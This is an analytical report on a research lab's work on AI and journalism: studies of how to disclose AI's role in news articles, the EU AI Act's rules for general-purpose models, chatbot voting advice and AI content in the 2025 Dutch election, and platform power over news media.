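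Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, worked on how to show who did what. Ten designers came up with 69 ideas, and the researchers built four of them:

- a short text describing what the AI and the journalist had done;
- a timeline with pictures of a person and a robot, showing how they divided the work;
- a timeline of five stages of production, with more detail when the reader moves the cursor over a stage;
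- a chatbot with a menu of questions about the article.

They tested these on 32 readers, using articles written mostly by a human or mostly by AI. Readers found the timelines clearest. The chatbot gave the most detail, but it was the hardest to understand and took the longest. Text, the format newspapers mostly use, was worst at explaining the individual steps. Readers most often ranked it last, and one said it looked like a legal disclaimer.

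The timeline with the robot made articles written mostly by humans seem more AI-made than the other designs did, while the timeline of stages made articles written mostly by AI seem more human than the text or the chatbot did. A publisher could therefore play down its use of AI through its choice of design, without saying anything false. The researchers didn't measure trust, so their study can't show whether any of the four designs avoids the transparency dilemma.

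The Lab's grant also supported *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026), which returns to the 34 readers from the earlier experiment. Many of them had suggested a short label that readers could click for more detail, as a compromise. Eight of the 11 who preferred a one-line label had proposed something like this. Prajod drew six of the readers' ideas, including an information button, a bar showing that an article is 70% human and 30% AI, and a label for articles made without AI.

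She argues that details on demand would resolve the conflict, because curious readers could find them and others wouldn't have to see them. This is plausible, but in the study by Kusters and colleagues, nine of the 32 readers didn't notice that they could get more information by moving the cursor. The percentage bar has a more basic problem, since it is unclear what 30% measures. AI might have written 30% of the words, or it might have chosen the facts without writing any of the text.

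A button also can't replace a label where the law requires one. Under Article 50(5), readers must get the information clearly and no later than when they first see the text. A visible line with a button beside it should satisfy that rule, and it is close to what the readers proposed. Prajod has drawn this version but hasn't yet tested whether it protects trust.

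## What has the Lab argued about AI law and elections, and has it changed policy?

The AI Act sorts AI by use, as the European Commission first proposed in April 2021. Under that proposal, software that screens job applicants could face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. ChatGPT can do both jobs, and its developer doesn't know which one a customer has in mind. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that this undermined the logic of the draft law. They published the essay on 16 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. It lists their affiliations as the Institute for Information Law and Northwestern University, so it is the work of one of the Lab's directors rather than of the Lab itself.

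### Why sorting by purpose fails

Helberger and Diakopoulos start from two differences between generative AI and the systems the Commission had in mind. Generative AI has no fixed context of use, and it is used on an enormous scale because anyone who can write a sentence can operate it. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within months, and OpenAI had trained it on some 300 billion words.

Under the draft, a system's risk class depended on the purpose its provider intended. With ChatGPT, customers choose the purpose, so the strict duties might begin only once somebody used it in a high-risk area. The essay calls this too late, since any bias or privacy violation in the model would already have spread to many other products. The draft also let providers avoid the strict duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, which left them little reason to deal with such problems early.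 But treating all generative AI as high-risk because somebody might use it that way could lead to over-regulation.

The authors' first proposal was therefore a separate "general-risk" category, with duties designed for this kind of AI.

Helberger and Diakopoulos also doubted that lawmakers could list the dangers in advance. The European Parliament was reportedly considering adding AI-written text that could pass as human-written to the high-risk list, but they thought that factual errors, misplaced trust in legal advice or breaches of privacy might matter more. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, makes very large platforms and search engines check regularly for harm to fundamental rights and society. Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested that providers of very large generative models could do the same.

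Finally, Helberger and Diakopoulos wanted regulators to examine whether the contract terms AI companies set for their customers were fair and adequate. OpenAI's terms already listed uses it considered riskier, including health care, finance and news, and put extra obligations on customers in those fields, so a newspaper using ChatGPT had to follow rules written by its supplier. They accepted that such terms can encourage responsible use, but argued that a company with more information and bargaining power can also use them to push liability onto its customers.

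They also coined the term "extraction fairness" for a problem with training data. The draft mainly covered whether data were complete, accurate and unbiased. A model could meet those criteria even if its developer had taken millions of articles without their creators' knowledge or permission, and without credit or payment.

### How much of this is in the final Act?

The separate category is the closest match. Articles 51 to 55 put duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, however customers use them. Uuk (2026) summarises these duties in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*. Providers must document their models, give developers who build on them the information they need, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models have only the last two duties, unless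 the model carries systemic risk. Lawmakers added these rules to the Act and kept the old sorting by use.

The AI Act adopts monitoring only in part. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, try to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. But the Act selects models mainly by capability, not by number of users as the Digital Services Act does for platforms, so a less capable model that millions of people use for news could escape the stricter duties. The two laws may also differ in emphasis. The Digital Services Act explicitly covers harm to democratic debate, whereas Uuk's examples of systemic risk from AI are large cyberattacks and chemical and biological threats.

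Providers have to inform the developers who depend on them, which reduces one imbalance, but nothing in Articles 51 to 55 lets a regulator judge whether the contracts between them are fair.

The five articles address extraction fairness somewhat better. The public summary gives creators some idea of what a company used, and the copyright policy relates to permission. But the articles don't require providers to credit or pay anyone.

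None of these matches proves that the essay influenced the law. According to Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, the institute and others warned in August 2021 that the draft did not deal with general-purpose AI. That November, the Slovenian presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, raised the idea of treating it separately. By late 2022 the member states had agreed to put some obligations on providers, and the essay comments on that newer draft. Open Future's *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023) notes that Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Theresa List also argued for borrowing from the platform law.

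The essay could have had some influence on Parliament, which adopted its own rules for these models four months later, in June 2023. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, cite the essay as part of the debate over whether such AI needed specific laws. The citation shows that other scholars read the essay, but it isn't evidence that legislators did.

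Uuk was answering critics who say ChatGPT made the Act obsolete, not Helberger and Diakopoulos in particular. He replies that ChatGPT made an existing gap politically impossible to ignore, and that legislators then filled it. His account supports the essay's diagnosis of the draft but makes it look less original. Uuk helped shape these rules, so he has an interest in presenting them as a success, but he also says their effectiveness will depend on enforcement.

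The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. More than twenty companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code that they can use to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

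### Chatbots and the Dutch election of 2025

The day before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, AlgoSoc published a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens on how likely they were to ask ChatGPT or a similar tool for advice on parties, candidates or election issues. Ten per cent thought it likely, 13% answered "maybe" and 77% thought it unlikely.

Age made a large difference, according to AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025):

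| Age | Likely | Maybe | Not likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 17.2% | 18.6% | 64.2% |
| 35–54 | 8.4% | 15.9% | 75.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.9% | 9.9% | 84.2% |

AlgoSoc extrapolated the total to 1.8 million citizens, but that is a tenth of the whole Dutch population, including children, so the number of voters must be lower. The survey also measured only intentions, so it can't show how many people went on to ask a chatbot or changed their vote as a result. AlgoSoc suspects that some respondents were too embarrassed to admit they would ask one, in which case the true share would be higher.

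The Dutch Data Protection Authority produced the evidence that chatbots give bad advice by comparing several of them with established online voting aids. In more than 56% of cases the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, and for one chatbot the figure was over 80%. They hardly ever suggested some other parties, such as the Christian Democrats, even to users whose views matched those parties perfectly. The test covers chatbots as of autumn 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

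Four researchers, including De León Williams, Votta and De Vreese, concluded in *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) that chatbots can subtly distort how voters see the political landscape. They worried most about people who decide late, because many voters turn to voting aids only days before an election. In the same survey, 69.2% of respondents worried that AI would give other people incorrect political information.

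The Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory (HEIO) also monitored social media, including AI-made content, during the 2025 campaign. HEIO's *Dutch Parliamentary Elections 2025* lists the University of Amsterdam as one of the observatory's five partners. The observatory reported "unprecedented digital pressure", according to EUobserver's *AI-driven digital manipulation ‘tested’ Dutch election integrity, researchers warn*. A Facebook page named in support of PVV leader Geert Wilders, which posted AI-made political content, had 74 million views between June and October.

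The Dutch government's *Commissiebrief Sociale Media en Inmenging* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 1 June, discusses HEIO's report and two others on the election. AI-generated content made up about 1.3% of the material but drew 23 times as much interaction as posts without AI. If that is an average per post, AI content attracted nearly a quarter of all interaction. The difference may simply be due to popular accounts using more AI, and people also comment on posts they dislike. The government said that all three reports judged the election free and fair, and that journalists, regulators and parties had corrected many false stories.

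### A study for the interior ministry

The Lab has a more direct connection to a study of how disinformation affects Dutch democracy and the rule of law, though it doesn't lead the study. In Vețeleanu's interview, de Vreese's mention of the Interior Ministry as a Lab partner links to a page about the study on the Lab's website. According to the ministry's *Brief van de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the ministry gave a subsidy to Wageningen University, with the University of Amsterdam and the Post-X Society foundation as equal partners.

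The researchers had two years from September 2024 to study the consequences of disinformation, ways to keep public debate open to everyone, and technologies that help spread or fight falsehoods. Plenty of foreign research already existed, but the ministry thought that too little of it applied to the Netherlands.

Dutch senators asked how the ministry had chosen the researchers. The ministry replied that it had invited independent academics to a meeting in March 2024 and drawn up a research question afterwards, and that a consortium then formed and applied for the money (Eerste Kamer, *Verslag van een nader schriftelijk overleg*, 2025). In its answer, the ministry described the consortium as independent but didn't mention any competing applications.

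The ministry is setting up an organisation to detect foreign campaigns that manipulate public debate, and it told parliament in June 2026 that the study would help shape the organisation's design. Parliament is due to receive the findings and an update on the organisation at the end of 2026. The ministry will also publish the necessary bill for consultation then.

### Newspapers that depend on platforms

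Helberger's other main concern is the power of large technology companies over the media. She describes this problem in a policy manual by Schiffrin, Kostic and colleagues (2025) for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), an intergovernmental security body. Helberger chaired the project with Anya Schiffrin, and Max van Drunen was responsible for the part on news visibility.

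The argument starts with how readers find journalism, which is increasingly through social media, search engines and AI tools. The companies that own these services decide what gets attention, and they take much of the advertising money that used to pay for reporting. Their systems also reward content that provokes a reaction, which encourages online abuse of journalists. These problems make each other worse, because a newspaper that fewer people see earns less, so it can publish less and do less to protect its journalists.

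Governments that have tried to correct this have found out how strong the companies are. Australia got Google and Meta to pay publishers, but Meta later declined to renew its contracts there. When Canada passed a similar law, Meta dropped news from its services there.

The OSCE's page on the launch quotes Schiffrin and Helberger as calling the present concentration of power "a threat to democracy". The manual recommends that governments first make platforms reveal how they rank content and let users choose ranking software from other suppliers. It recommends that only countries with strong courts and institutions then consider making platforms give journalism more prominence. For generative AI, the manual calls for answers to link to the original news sources, preferably several. It also calls for creators to have the right to know when a company uses their work, to opt in, and to be paid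 fairly. These rights would fill much of the gap that the AI Act left in extraction fairness.

The manual also proposes a tax on digital services to support public-interest media, with independent bodies distributing the money. For the longer term, it recommends that governments invest in new public-interest infrastructure so that news organisations can reach people without the big platforms.

Some of these measures could increase the dependence they are meant to reduce. A newspaper with a guaranteed place on Facebook has less reason to leave, and one funded by a platform tax has an interest in the platforms' profits. The manual warns about the first danger and presents its measures as temporary relief. It also acknowledges that somebody has to decide what counts as public-interest journalism, and that governments could abuse this power to favour friendly media. On this point it cites the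 paper on RADio by Vrijenhoek and her colleagues as evidence that diversity is hard to define and measure.

### Has any of it changed policy?

The Lab's directors often advise public bodies. Kongpetsak (2026) reports in *SDU professor receives prestigious Dutch award for research on AI and democracy* that de Vreese has advised the Danish and Dutch governments, the European Commission and the European Parliament. Helberger, de Vreese and their colleagues wrote the Council of Europe's study of generative AI and democracy, and the Lab made recommendations for the AI Act in 2023. Official bodies evidently value their expertise, but may not follow their advice.

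The OSCE manual came closer to policy, because the organisation's media freedom representative published it as guidance for governments. But it isn't binding, and it states that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily the OSCE's. The citation of RADio isn't much evidence of outside influence either, since van Drunen and Helberger work closely with Vrijenhoek.

The disinformation study may have the best chance of a traceable result, because the ministry has said in advance where it will use the findings. The study's contribution would still be hard to measure. In the 2024–2025 parliamentary year the Dutch government was already preparing new powers to detect disinformation campaigns, and HEIO and the Rathenau Institute, which advises parliament on technology, have since recommended better monitoring too. The Lab's contribution would be smaller than the study's, because the Lab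 is only part of one partner in the consortium.

Evidence of an effect would be something like a legislator tracing a clause to the Lab's advice, or readers becoming better informed because a newspaper used the Lab's methods. None of these cases includes such evidence, and the recommender measures at Ekstra Bladet did not get beyond prototypes.

In June 2026, NWO awarded de Vreese the Stevin Prize, the highest Dutch award for research that benefits society. He received 1.5 million euros for research and for putting its results to use. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Professor Claes de Vreese wins Stevin Prize 2026* (2026), the selection committee praised his advice to governments, his media appearances, his research methods and the institutions he has built, which it said had "real impact on society".

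The prize is for one person's whole career, though, and the committee didn't name the Lab in its published remarks. De Vreese also directs a centre for digital democracy in Denmark, and the Carlsberg Foundation's *Prize recipient 2025* had already credited his research with impact at EU level. NWO is also the Lab's main funder, so the award is not an outside evaluation of the Lab.

De Vreese's tests of impact don't require a documented effect. Besides partners who use the results or come back for more, he counts networks that last and grow, and research that politicians take up. The Lab's work with media companies and ministries meets at least some of these tests. But research can pass them without doing any good, since a newspaper could adopt one of the Lab's AI labels, which would count as impact, and still lose its readers' trust.
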